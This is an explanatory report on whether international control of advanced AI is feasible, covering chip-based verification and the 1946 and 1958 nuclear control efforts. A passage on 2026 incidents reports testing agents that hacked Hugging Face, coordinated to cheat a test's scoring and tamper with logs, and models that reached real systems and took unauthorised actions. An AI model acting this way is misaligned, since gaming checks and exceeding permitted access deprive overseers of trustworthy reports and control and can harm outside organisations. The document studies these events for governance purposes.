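# Feasibility of International Control Regimes for Advanced AI

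## What international control of AI would have to do

International control of a technology means binding limits that states agree to and that more than one of them checks or carries out. States have built this kind of control for nuclear material and chemical weapons, but not for artificial intelligence (AI).

Any international agreement to control AI depends on verification, which is how each party checks whether the others are complying. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium, but a finished AI model is a computer file. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the size of the top openly published models at about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A control regime for AI therefore has to start with what is used to make the model.

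### Making a model and running it

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is its weight. The developer feeds the network examples, and whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). After enough rounds, the network can write code or answer a chemistry question, though no programmer wrote rules for either.

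Building an advanced AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Much of the data comes from the internet. The algorithms are the methods that turn data into a working model, and skilled people are needed to devise them. Compute is the amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). AI chips, specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres, perform these calculations.

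Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they then train the network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training refines the result, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and needs less compute but a lot of human labour. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

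Running one copy of a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. A company with millions of users needs many copies, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) estimated that most AI compute already went to inference. But someone who wants to run one copy for a harmful purpose needs very little compute.

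Because of that gap, Barnett wants limits to take effect before a dangerous model exists. Afterwards, nobody can prove that every copy is gone, because ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves more along the way. The distinction between training a model and running it is also less clear than it was. "Reasoning" models give better answers when they compute for longer during use, and a model good enough to do AI research could improve the algorithms just by running, with no giant training run to detect.

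### Why proposals start with chips

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable. First, outsiders can detect it. A cluster of 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and by one estimate only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Second, an owner can stop others from using a chip by unplugging it. Third, anyone can count chips and measure their speed. Fourth, a few firms dominate the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits.

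Data and algorithms are much harder to control than chips. Once someone posts a paper, others can copy it for almost nothing. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Researchers fall somewhere in between. Barnett thinks so few of them can advance the frontier that a state would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. But inspectors can't measure what a researcher knows the way they can count chips.

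In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found physical assets far easier to govern than non-physical ones. He judged that AI may suit a nuclear-style regime if it poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that can be monitored. The second condition is the most doubtful, because someone who steals a frontier model can use it without the enormous resources needed to build it.

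*The LLM Mirage* (2026) disputes the focus on compute and attributes it to convenience. It argues that performance depends on data, algorithms and compute together, but that governments could count compute and already had export controls that suited it. Sastry and colleagues partly concede this when they call training compute a high-level proxy for what a model can do.

Compute also becomes a less reliable proxy for capability as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 10,000 chips today and training time stays fixed, an equally capable model would need about 3,300 chips a year later at the low estimate and about 170 at the high one. After two years at the high rate, it would need about three. Chips are the easiest input to observe, but how long observing them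 stays useful depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

### Three questions inside "is it feasible?"

International control of AI is technically feasible if the parties could detect violations, institutionally feasible if states could build a body able to act on what it detects, and politically feasible if states would accept the arrangement and keep it. People who disagree about whether control is feasible often have different kinds of feasibility in mind.

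Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that two states that want to know how many AI chips the other has could immediately send inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. This requires no new technology, but it is politically hard because each government has to admit a rival's inspectors, possibly to military sites.

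Chips that report their own location could replace most foreign inspectors. That would ease the political problem but make the engineering harder, because an owner who extracts a chip's secret key can make it report a false position. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. It cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which counts the calculations a chip performs, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and then another 4 years to be present in enough chips.

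Either method would still leave open who interprets the results and decides how to respond. If 2,000 chips are missing from this month's count, someone has to decide whether they broke or the owner diverted them to a forbidden use, and then what happens next. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) takes no position on the design of the verifying body, on the ground that this is mainly a political matter. That is reasonable in a technical paper, but a treaty would have to specify the design.

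Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification of many AI agreements is "likely feasible", even at short notice, but that the vast majority of the methods they survey still need years of research. Both can be true only because physical access can substitute for missing technology. They assume substantial political will from the start, so their conclusion is very weak evidence about whether states would agree.

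### The main options

The proposals differ in what they would forbid:

- A limit on large training runs would forbid anyone to train a model with more than an agreed amount of compute.
- Rules on use would govern what people may do with models once they exist, for example by forbidding work on biological weapons.
- A halt would stop the development of more capable models, which means restricting research as well as chips.
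- A shared international project would move the riskiest development into one laboratory that several states run together.
- A slowdown agreed by the leading states would limit the speed of the riskiest work, above all AI research done by AI, without stopping all progress.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that models would keep improving under a training limit, because data and algorithms improve. However, the limit would be easy to loosen, since the signatories would only have to raise a number.

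Barnett argues that steering, slowing and halting AI all need largely the same mechanisms, because each requires governments to monitor how AI chips are used. If he is right, governments could build much of the verification system before they settle on a policy. Rules on how AI is used would be harder to verify because they require someone to monitor inference, which by Barnett's figures can run on a handful of chips almost anywhere.

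### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents (models that use tools and pursue goals with little supervision) could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The half-hour figure is now out of date.

Between 7 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the events, and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents, each supposedly sealed in its own test environment, used an unsanctioned message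 board and had a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then coordinated research over several days into tricking the scoring system, and tried to tamper with logs.

On 30 July a second developer, Anthropic, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A fourth case was disclosed on 9 September. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed this case, and that a wider search of 481 million found no others. The UK's AI Security Institute had meanwhile reported a separate incident from its own testing, in which a Claude model that had deliberately been given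 internet access took unauthorised actions online.

The incidents matter for international control because two leading developers failed to keep their models inside a test environment, and one of them needed a second, far larger search to find everything that had happened on its own machines. A foreign government trying to establish the same facts would start with much less information. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, though. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a configuration error can be fixed.

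The automation of AI research limits how long countries have to establish controls. Barnett lists the companies' race to automate this research among the trends that could make restraint impossible. Inspectors can interview human researchers about their work, but he expects restrictions aimed at humans to be far less effective once models do the research.

Political concern about AI has also grown. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a blog post by josefely (2026), quotes an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Respondents gave up nothing by answering, so the poll is weak evidence that voters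 would accept the sacrifices a treaty would require.

### The case against control

AI already helps in medicine, education and scientific research. Limiting its development would prevent some further benefits, and the loss could be large. Finke accepts this and observes that most proposals therefore plan for an end to the limits. Barnett's regime would let people go on using existing models, which would protect current benefits but would not help a patient whose treatment depends on a model that the treaty prevented anyone from training. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how large one thinks the danger is.

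Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may be left exposed. Barnett proposes spending a little now on tracking chips and building monitoring tools, so that restraint remains possible later. This is a good argument for preparation but a much weaker one for signing a halt.

Others doubt that restraint would make the world safer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating work on artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level ability, could increase strategic stability. But stability between governments is only part of the problem if the danger also comes from systems that their own developers fail to contain.

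Control may not need to be international. Scher and Thiergart concede that the United States might manage with domestic regulation, at least in the short term, if export controls preserve its lead and strong security prevents the theft of model weights. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by around seven months.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models what happens when the leader in AI stops alone. Each month, the follower gains whatever its own research yields, plus about 10.6% of the remaining capability gap, which it picks up from the leader's work. This borrowing supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start but shrinks as the gap closes, so a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its initial lead. In the model, a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch up, or 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader.

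Gan also finds that some domestic safety rules backfire when the rival keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the world's overall risk, because it slows the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. Gan takes the twelve-month figure from a published scenario, so the model can't establish how long a real pause would be safe. It does show that the answer depends on the follower's own chips and how much it can copy. One state may be able to regulate alone for some months, but a restraint meant to last for years would have to include the rival.

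The objection about concentrated power has been answered least fully. Sastry and colleagues report the worry that licences for large-scale compute would shut out competitors, centralise power and invite regulatory capture, where the regulated firms end up steering the regulator. Three American companies already dominate cloud computing outside China, and control would increase this concentration. Barnett recommends that states limit how many chips small buyers can purchase directly and keep chip manufacturing among a few firms, because a few large owners are easier to watch. Sastry and colleagues discuss guardrails that might reduce the danger, and warn that poorly executed compute governance would carry serious risks of its own.

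## The 1946 reports on controlling atomic energy

Proposals to control AI through its chips follow an approach that American officials worked out for uranium in 1946. That January, five months after the US dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Secretary of State formed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for talks on atomic energy at the United Nations. The committee appointed five consultants to write a concrete plan.

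The group's chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. Its physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The other three members were executives at New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. The group worked almost full time for a little over seven weeks, toured Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and had unlimited access to secret information.

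The consultants had expected only to list options, but they agreed unanimously on a single plan. The State Department published it in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The report examines technical and institutional feasibility, and the consultants stated that they had not tried to settle how to win other nations' agreement.

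### Six tests for a workable plan

Barnard and colleagues set out what any plan would have to do:

1. Cut the job of enforcement down to a manageable size.
2. Give clear and reliable danger signals, early enough for other nations to act.
3. Provide security if it works, and leave a nation such as the United States relatively secure if it collapses.
4. Promote the useful side of atomic energy as well as policing the dangerous side.
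5. Adapt to new dangers as the field develops.
6. Involve international action and minimise rivalry between nations in the dangerous work.

The second test is about warning time, which runs from the detection of a violation to the moment it gives the violator a serious advantage. The third test caused trouble later because the consultants applied it mainly from the American point of view.

### Why inspection alone would fail

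The consultants eventually rejected the obvious scheme of 1945, in which nations would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check. They had started with that scheme themselves.

The reports' argument starts with physics. Only about one part in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235 (U-235), the form that can sustain a chain reaction. A country can make bomb material by separating the U-235 from the rest (enrichment) or by running a reactor that turns some of the other uranium into plutonium. Producing nuclear electricity involves much the same steps. If a treaty allows power stations but forbids bombs, most of the equipment for making a bomb is legal, and inspectors have to work out what its owner intends.

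Rivalry makes that harder. As long as nations own plants they could switch to making weapons, each has reason to suspect the others, and that suspicion gives it a motive to cheat. Barnard and colleagues thought this pressure would defeat any system of policing.

The 1946 reports also doubted that inspectors could keep up. Every stage from mine to bomb would need its own checks, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. The inspectors would have to understand each process as well as its operators did, but an agency that only inspected would fall behind the science. Inspectors could not look for a device if they did not know the principle it worked on, and an operator who found a better method would have good reason to hide it.

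Inspectors would also be hard to recruit. The consultants cited an estimate that one nationally run diffusion plant, a type of enrichment plant, would need 300 inspectors for any real hope of preventing diversion (the movement of material from a permitted use to a forbidden one). The inspectors would have to check people of every rank as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists worked. They would have "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Local people, Americans included, would resent foreigners who pried into industrial secrets, and accusations of bribery and intimidation would follow.

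The overlap between peaceful and military work is a stronger objection than staffing or friction. A frightened government might decide to accept those two problems, but the overlap is a fact of physics that more funding cannot remove. Barnard and colleagues rejected inspection only as the main safeguard where nations may produce bomb material themselves, and they called it a vital part of any system. States later tried the approach that Barnard and colleagues had ruled out, since modern nuclear inspection leaves enrichment plants under national control.

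### An authority that runs the dangerous work

The consultants proposed changing what counts as a violation. An international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and run everything that could lead to a bomb, and nobody else could legally do this work for any purpose. Inspectors would no longer need to judge motives, because a uranium mine opened by anyone but the Authority would itself be a violation. The consultants argued that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to catch the misuse of a lawful one.

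The reports classed an activity as dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting raw materials, producing enough U-235 or plutonium of suitable quality, and turning that material into a weapon. The Authority would therefore monopolise uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors under licence. They could also run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, meaning U-235 or plutonium that the Authority had mixed with another substance to make it unfit for bombs.

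Barnard and colleagues considered these power reactors a marginal case. They estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one would need two or three years to make a few bombs. National reactors would also depend on the Authority's own plants for fuel. Those plants would generate about as much electricity as the reactors they supplied, so about half of all nuclear power would remain an international monopoly.

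An authority that ran plants would avoid several weaknesses of one that only inspected them. Its engineers would know the latest methods from doing research, and the work would attract better people than policing could. The engineers could also choose plant designs, and even ore deposits, that made auditing easy. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government to grant access. Some proposals for a shared AI laboratory have since borrowed from this design.

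The consultants admitted that nothing would physically stop a government from seizing an Authority plant on its own soil, and they expected any UN guard to be little more than a token. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles across countries so that, after a seizure, the other nations would have facilities of their own. They estimated that the seizing state would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. That warning time depended on keeping stocks small and, where possible, denatured.

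### Handing over secrets and plants

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the plan would have ended its monopoly gradually. Delegates at the UN would first receive enough theory to judge whether the proposals could work. Once governments had created the Authority, it would receive most of the remaining science. It would receive industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb last. The Authority would also take physical control in a similar order, from raw materials to production plants to explosives. The United States could keep making bombs at first, and the plan set no date for it to stop.

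Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a five-year foreign bomb programme by up to a year. It seriously doubted that any nation apart from Britain and Canada could run a programme that fast.

Under this schedule, a breakdown at any point would leave the United States ahead, because its plants would stay on American soil throughout. The Soviet Union would be much worse off, since it would have opened its territory to foreign geologists and would still have no bomb.

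Barnard and colleagues treated the schedule of stages as a separate matter for negotiators. They thought it might decide whether nations accepted the plan but would not affect whether the finished system could operate. They were right about the finished system, but nations could only reach it by going through the stages, which were the most dangerous part for a country without a bomb.

### What the UN's scientists found

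The UN had created its own Atomic Energy Commission, with twelve member states, in January 1946. By the end of July its delegates were struggling to reconcile American and Soviet proposals, and they asked a committee of scientists, one from each member state, whether effective control was possible. The scientists unanimously adopted their answer on 26 September, and the Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) contains it in full. They found no basis "in the available scientific facts" for supposing that effective control was technologically infeasible. They did not discuss political feasibility or recommend a particular system.

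The scientists knew of no technical obstacle to control, which is weaker than finding that control would work. They had seen only public information, which meant pre-war physics and what had come out after Hiroshima. The Soviet member voted for the report with the reservation that its information was limited and incomplete, which made most of its conclusions hypothetical and conditional.

The scientists had admitted the same limits themselves, so raising them was not necessarily obstruction. Their estimate of how many bombs the world's raw materials could supply each year ranged from 70 to 3,500. They also conceded that someone might have made a major discovery in secret, though they thought such a discovery was unlikely to seriously undermine their analysis.

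By 31 December the Commission had made a stronger claim, declaring control feasible "scientifically, technologically, and practically". Eleven days earlier, it had voted to base its findings on principles that the American delegate had proposed. The word "practically" went well beyond the evidence, because the Commission had still not studied in any detail the control agency's powers, staffing or finances, or the transition to full control.

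The Commission's more useful work was a study of which safeguards each stage of production would need:

| Stage | Safeguard judged necessary | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and mills | Inspection with unrestricted access | A few pounds of nuclear fuel take many tons of ore, so petty theft hardly matters |
| Refineries and chemical plants | Inspection, plus the right to shut the plant for a stock count | Normal processing losses could hide diversion |
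| Enrichment plants | International management | Nobody could reliably match the material going in with the material coming out |
| Large reactors and plutonium extraction | International management of extraction plants and some reactors | Measurement was unreliable here too |
| Small research reactors | Licences and periodic inspection | They hold too little material to matter, unless there are many of them |
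| Secret bomb workshops | None that would work | They are small and easy to hide, so control has to stop the fuel from reaching them |

The study differs from the American plan on mining. Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to own or lease the world's uranium deposits and do all the mining. The UN Atomic Energy Commission thought inspectors could adequately monitor the mines and that international ownership was not mandatory. It wanted international managers in enrichment plants, partly because inspectors could not measure accurately enough and partly because the product was so dangerous. The Commission's case against inspection is more selective than the American one, because part of it would weaken if measurement improved.

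### How the technical claims held up

Denaturing is the best-known mistake in the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, write that denaturing is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was. That is right about plutonium but too sweeping about uranium. U-235 diluted with enough ordinary uranium can't make a practical bomb, and reversing the dilution takes an enrichment plant. Plutonium has no equally effective diluent. The unwanted forms of plutonium that build up in reactor fuel make a bomb harder to design but don't prevent one.

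The consultants noted that a country could remove the denaturant with complex installations, and that new bomb designs might make denatured material usable, though they called the second prospect dubious. But they treated uranium and plutonium alike, and denaturing was their reason for letting nations run power reactors. Their claim about denaturing was wrong for plutonium, and the caveats only partly cover the error. The UN's scientists were more careful, and described denaturing as a suggestion that would help only to the extent that it proved feasible and effective.

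The consultants' central claim about uranium, that every route to a bomb starts with it, still holds. But they were too optimistic about how easily an authority could keep track of it. They thought rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions, which would limit the area to search, though they expected prospectors to find many new sources. The UN's scientists pointed out that uranium could also come from vanadium ores, old mine waste and industrial slag, and expected supplies to grow greatly. Kazakhstan, Australia and Namibia later became major producers, but none was on the scientists' list of principal sources. The Authority would have had to monitor many more sources than its designers hoped.

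Barnard and colleagues also argued that the whole effort, from mine to bomb, was too vast to hide. Enrichment at Oak Ridge took enormous buildings and huge amounts of power. They thought this would probably always be true, but added that it was "not a law of nature". The caveat was justified, because gas centrifuges later made enrichment plants much smaller and let them use far less power.

The remarks on fusion look worse. The consultants wrote that the sun gets its energy by fusing light nuclei, and that maintaining such reactions on earth would not be possible for the foreseeable future. Less than seven years later, in November 1952, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion. Read literally, the passage is correct, because a hydrogen bomb produces only a brief burst of fusion. But an ordinary reader in 1946 would have concluded that fusion weapons were nothing to worry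 about. Los Alamos physicists had studied such a weapon during the war, and the consultants warned that security had kept some facts out of their report, so the passage may reflect secrecy more than ignorance.

The plan's logic also applied to the hydrogen bomb, which needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off. An authority that controlled uranium would therefore have controlled hydrogen bombs too. But the hydrogen bomb would have made failing to detect a few hidden bombs much more dangerous.

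Officials also misjudged how fast others would catch up. The consultants expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after they finished their report. Two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, came closer in 1944, when they advised that other countries could catch up within four years.

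The consultants' best prediction, that uranium would remain indispensable, rested on physics and has no counterpart in AI. AI chips are indispensable for now, but the number a developer needs for a given capability falls each year as algorithms improve. A regime based on counting chips would therefore have to keep tightening its limits, whereas physics largely fixes the amount of uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb.

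### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

The American delegate to the Commission was Bernard Baruch, a financier. The plan he presented on 14 June 1946 kept the outline of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, but he had changed it in several ways that made it more hawkish and pro-business, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

Baruch's most contentious change concerned the veto, which let each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, block its decisions. He wanted to abolish the veto in atomic matters and promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which might include atomic attack. He also changed the plan to leave uranium mining and refining to private industry and to make a survey of Soviet resources one of the first steps.

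Zaidi and Dafoe call the resulting sequence a hidden American veto. The Soviet Union would have revealed secret information at the start, while the United States gave up little and could have withdrawn. They suggest three motives for Baruch's changes: to make the plan his own, to reduce the risk to the United States if it failed, and to protect private business.

On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty coming into force. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. The veto would remain, and two UN committees would organise the exchange of information and oversee compliance. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have disarmed before knowing whether anyone could verify Soviet compliance. Each government was asking the other to give up its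 main advantage first.

The veto dominated the argument, though Zaidi and Dafoe judge that it probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a major power that broke the treaty was the threat of war, whatever the voting rules. In late December the Soviet representative declined to discuss the Commission's draft report, and even then the committee preparing it could not agree on a sentence denying violators protection "by veto or otherwise". The Polish delegate saw little point in any report until the permanent members agreed in principle.

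In the final vote, ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Diplomats understood the abstentions as an effective veto. The American and Soviet bomb programmes continued throughout the talks. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

### Could any plan have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. The US and Soviet governments expected different things from control, had conflicting interests around the world, and had grown more distrustful of each other since early 1945. By mid-1946 the US administration had lost any hope it once had of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe describe Soviet motives similarly, citing the historians Craig and Radchenko, who argue from Soviet sources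 that Moscow never expected the Gromyko plan to succeed and proposed it for publicity, and perhaps to learn about the American programme.

If that is right, Baruch's changes made little difference. The Soviet Union had sped up its bomb project after Hiroshima, and its demand for disarmament within three months was incompatible with any gradual plan. But this is uncertain, because the Soviet government never received the Acheson-Lilienthal plan as a formal offer without Baruch's changes, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written relatively little about the Soviet side. They also mention another historian's view that Baruch designed his plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. If he did, its failure is poor evidence of how a sincere offer would have fared.

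Earlier approaches may have had better prospects. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on control before distrust hardened. He gave no details of how control would work. In December 1945 the State Department showed the Soviets a plan in which later stages could begin before earlier ones were complete. Baruch's offer six months later was less flexible, though the technical analysis behind the American position had improved.

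The episode is still somewhat encouraging. The United States officially adopted a version of a plan to give an international body the world's uranium mines and bomb plants, an idea that would normally have sounded absurd. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the shock of the bomb and the sense of crisis after the war. They also stress the value of support from "realists", people who think about foreign policy in terms of national power. Secretary of State James Byrnes, who had taken a hawkish line, accepted a cooperative approach once he saw that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

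But such support was fragile, because members of the coalition had different reasons for joining, some of them cynical. Scientists had great influence over the proposals, but opponents could dismiss them as politically naive. Secrecy hindered discussion, and the public was influential but poorly informed. Governments mostly improvised, with short-term aims and bad information. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that these lessons come from a single case, and one or two different chance events might have changed the outcome.

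Zaidi and Dafoe also list reasons why AI could be harder to control. Private companies develop it, and it is already used throughout the economy, so restrictions would cost more. No AI disaster has yet shown the public the danger as vividly as Hiroshima did. Nuclear rivals also have a natural stopping point, because more weapons add little once a state can reliably retaliate after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent for AI. But they thought in 2021 that some conditions were more favorable to control than in 1946, because the great powers knew more about each other than Washington and Moscow had then, and their interests were less opposed.

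## The 1958 Geneva conference on detecting nuclear tests

After the 1946 proposals for an international atomic authority failed, governments looked for narrower limits, and by the mid-1950s a ban on nuclear test explosions was the leading candidate. Fallout made a ban urgent. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. A ban also looked fairly easy to verify, because a test in the open air sends out a pressure wave and scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect. A test deep underground does neither, and for the next five years the main technical dispute was whether outsiders could detect one.

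### What the experts had to answer

In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides study how to detect violations of a test ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected at first that a ban was a political matter, then agreed. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviets expected the talks to be a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was possible.

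The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet team, which included a senior diplomat. The three American members, led by James Fisk, were all scientists, and the State Department sent only junior observers. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the Americans to treat the work as "a purely scientific technical job".

That instruction didn't address the hardest decision, which was how large a secret test the parties could tolerate. Someone has to set that limit because any network misses explosions below some size. Jacobson and Stein (1966), drawing on interviews with many of the participants, found in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that the Eisenhower administration never chose a figure and left the matter to its delegation. An AI treaty would raise the same problem, since engineers can estimate how large a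 training run might escape notice but can't determine what size is acceptable.

The Americans had about five weeks to prepare. They relied partly on a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe. In April the panel had reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, plus mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions as small as one or two kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). It also judged that a ban would favour the United States, which was ahead in weapons technology. When Bethe briefed the National Security Council, its members spent about 40 minutes on the military balance and five on detection. The panel had given little thought to deliberate cheating, and the physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a ban, stressed this weakness.

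### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Distant stations can detect a deep underground test only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. Monitors therefore have to detect an event and then determine whether it was a test or an earthquake.

The experts relied on the P-wave, the seismic wave that travels fastest and arrives first. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. If even one station clearly records a downward first motion, the event was an earthquake.

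This method is vulnerable to background noise because the ground is never quite still. If the signal is faint, a seismologist may miss the first small upward swing, read the downward swing that follows, and mistake a bomb for an earthquake. The Western scientists therefore wanted clear first motions at five stations. Even then, the method could only show that an event was natural. To prove that a bomb had gone off, inspectors would have to visit the site and find radioactive debris.

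In July 1958 the experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, Rainier. The United States had fired this 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada the previous September to see whether burial would trap the fallout. Few instruments were in place to record it. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that stations had detected the signal no more than 250 miles away. After scientists protested, it revised the distance to about 2,300 miles because of a trace from Alaska, but that instrument had recorded many other signals of similar size on the same day. The conference extrapolated all its conclusions about underground tests from Rainier, with support from theory and experience with chemical explosives.

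### Three proposed networks

| Proposal | Control posts | Estimated ability to identify underground events |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet (Fedorov) | 100 to 110 | By a Western estimate, 5% at 1 kiloton, 50% at 5 kilotons and 90% at 20 kilotons |
| American (Richard Latter and Harold Brown) | About 650 | 90% at 1 kiloton |
| British (William Penney) | 160 to 170 on land, plus about 10 ships | 90% at 5 kilotons, and a small percentage at 1 kiloton |

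The Soviets apparently spaced their posts by how far the sound of an explosion carries through air, and proposed using existing earthquake stations to help detect underground tests. The Western scientists objected that a government running its own stations could disguise a bomb as an earthquake by switching a few wires, which would make an upward motion appear as a downward one on the record.

Latter and Brown, two young physicists, calculated how many posts it would take to get five clear first motions from a one-kiloton test. Fedorov made clear that the Soviet Union would not accept a network that size. Penney, who led the British delegation, kept the American method but relaxed the target to five kilotons. That change alone cut the network by about three-quarters. It also left about a tenth of earthquakes of that size unidentified, or 20 to 100 a year worldwide, and inspectors might have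 to visit those sites.

When Penney presented his system on 5 August, Fisk suggested a report that would list all three systems with their strengths and limits, but Fedorov would only agree to a report with one. Over the next six days Fisk tried to find out whether Washington considered Penney's system an acceptable risk, but he never got that assurance. On 11 August the two sides agreed to recommend a version of it anyway, so the scientists had in effect set the threshold themselves. In their communiqué they called a control system "technically feasible" and added that it would have "certain capabilities and limitations", though most people probably noticed only the first part. The day after the communiqué, Eisenhower offered to open treaty negotiations on 31 October and to suspend American tests for a year.

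Scoville, an American adviser, left the conference convinced that the Soviets were serious. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, he counted three major Soviet concessions: 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet soil with at least 30 staff each, foreign observers on flights that collected air samples, and the principle of on-site inspection. The Soviets had also pressed for a system sensitive to one kiloton, which a government planning to cheat would have been unlikely to do. He predicted that Moscow would openly abandon an agreement rather than risk getting caught violating it.

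### How the estimate fell apart

In October 1958, just before the negotiations opened, the United States conducted eight more underground tests in the Hardtack II series. Only two, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), produced enough seismic data to be very useful. Their signals were weaker than the Rainier test had led people to expect.

American seismologists reexamined the Rainier records and found that the seven stations behind the original estimate had given unusually high readings. The analysts had also disregarded three stations at similar distances that hadn't recorded the test. The seismologists lowered Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so a bomb with a weaker signal can be confused with many more earthquakes. The new data also suggested that a first motion had to be three times as strong as the background noise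 to be readable, rather than twice as strong, as the experts had assumed.

On 5 January 1959, American diplomats told the Soviets that Penney's network would reach its 90% mark at about 20 kilotons instead of five. Later that month Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told a Senate subcommittee that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, he estimated that 100 to 500 of them would be in the Soviet Union and China, though Jacobson and Stein give 100 to 600.

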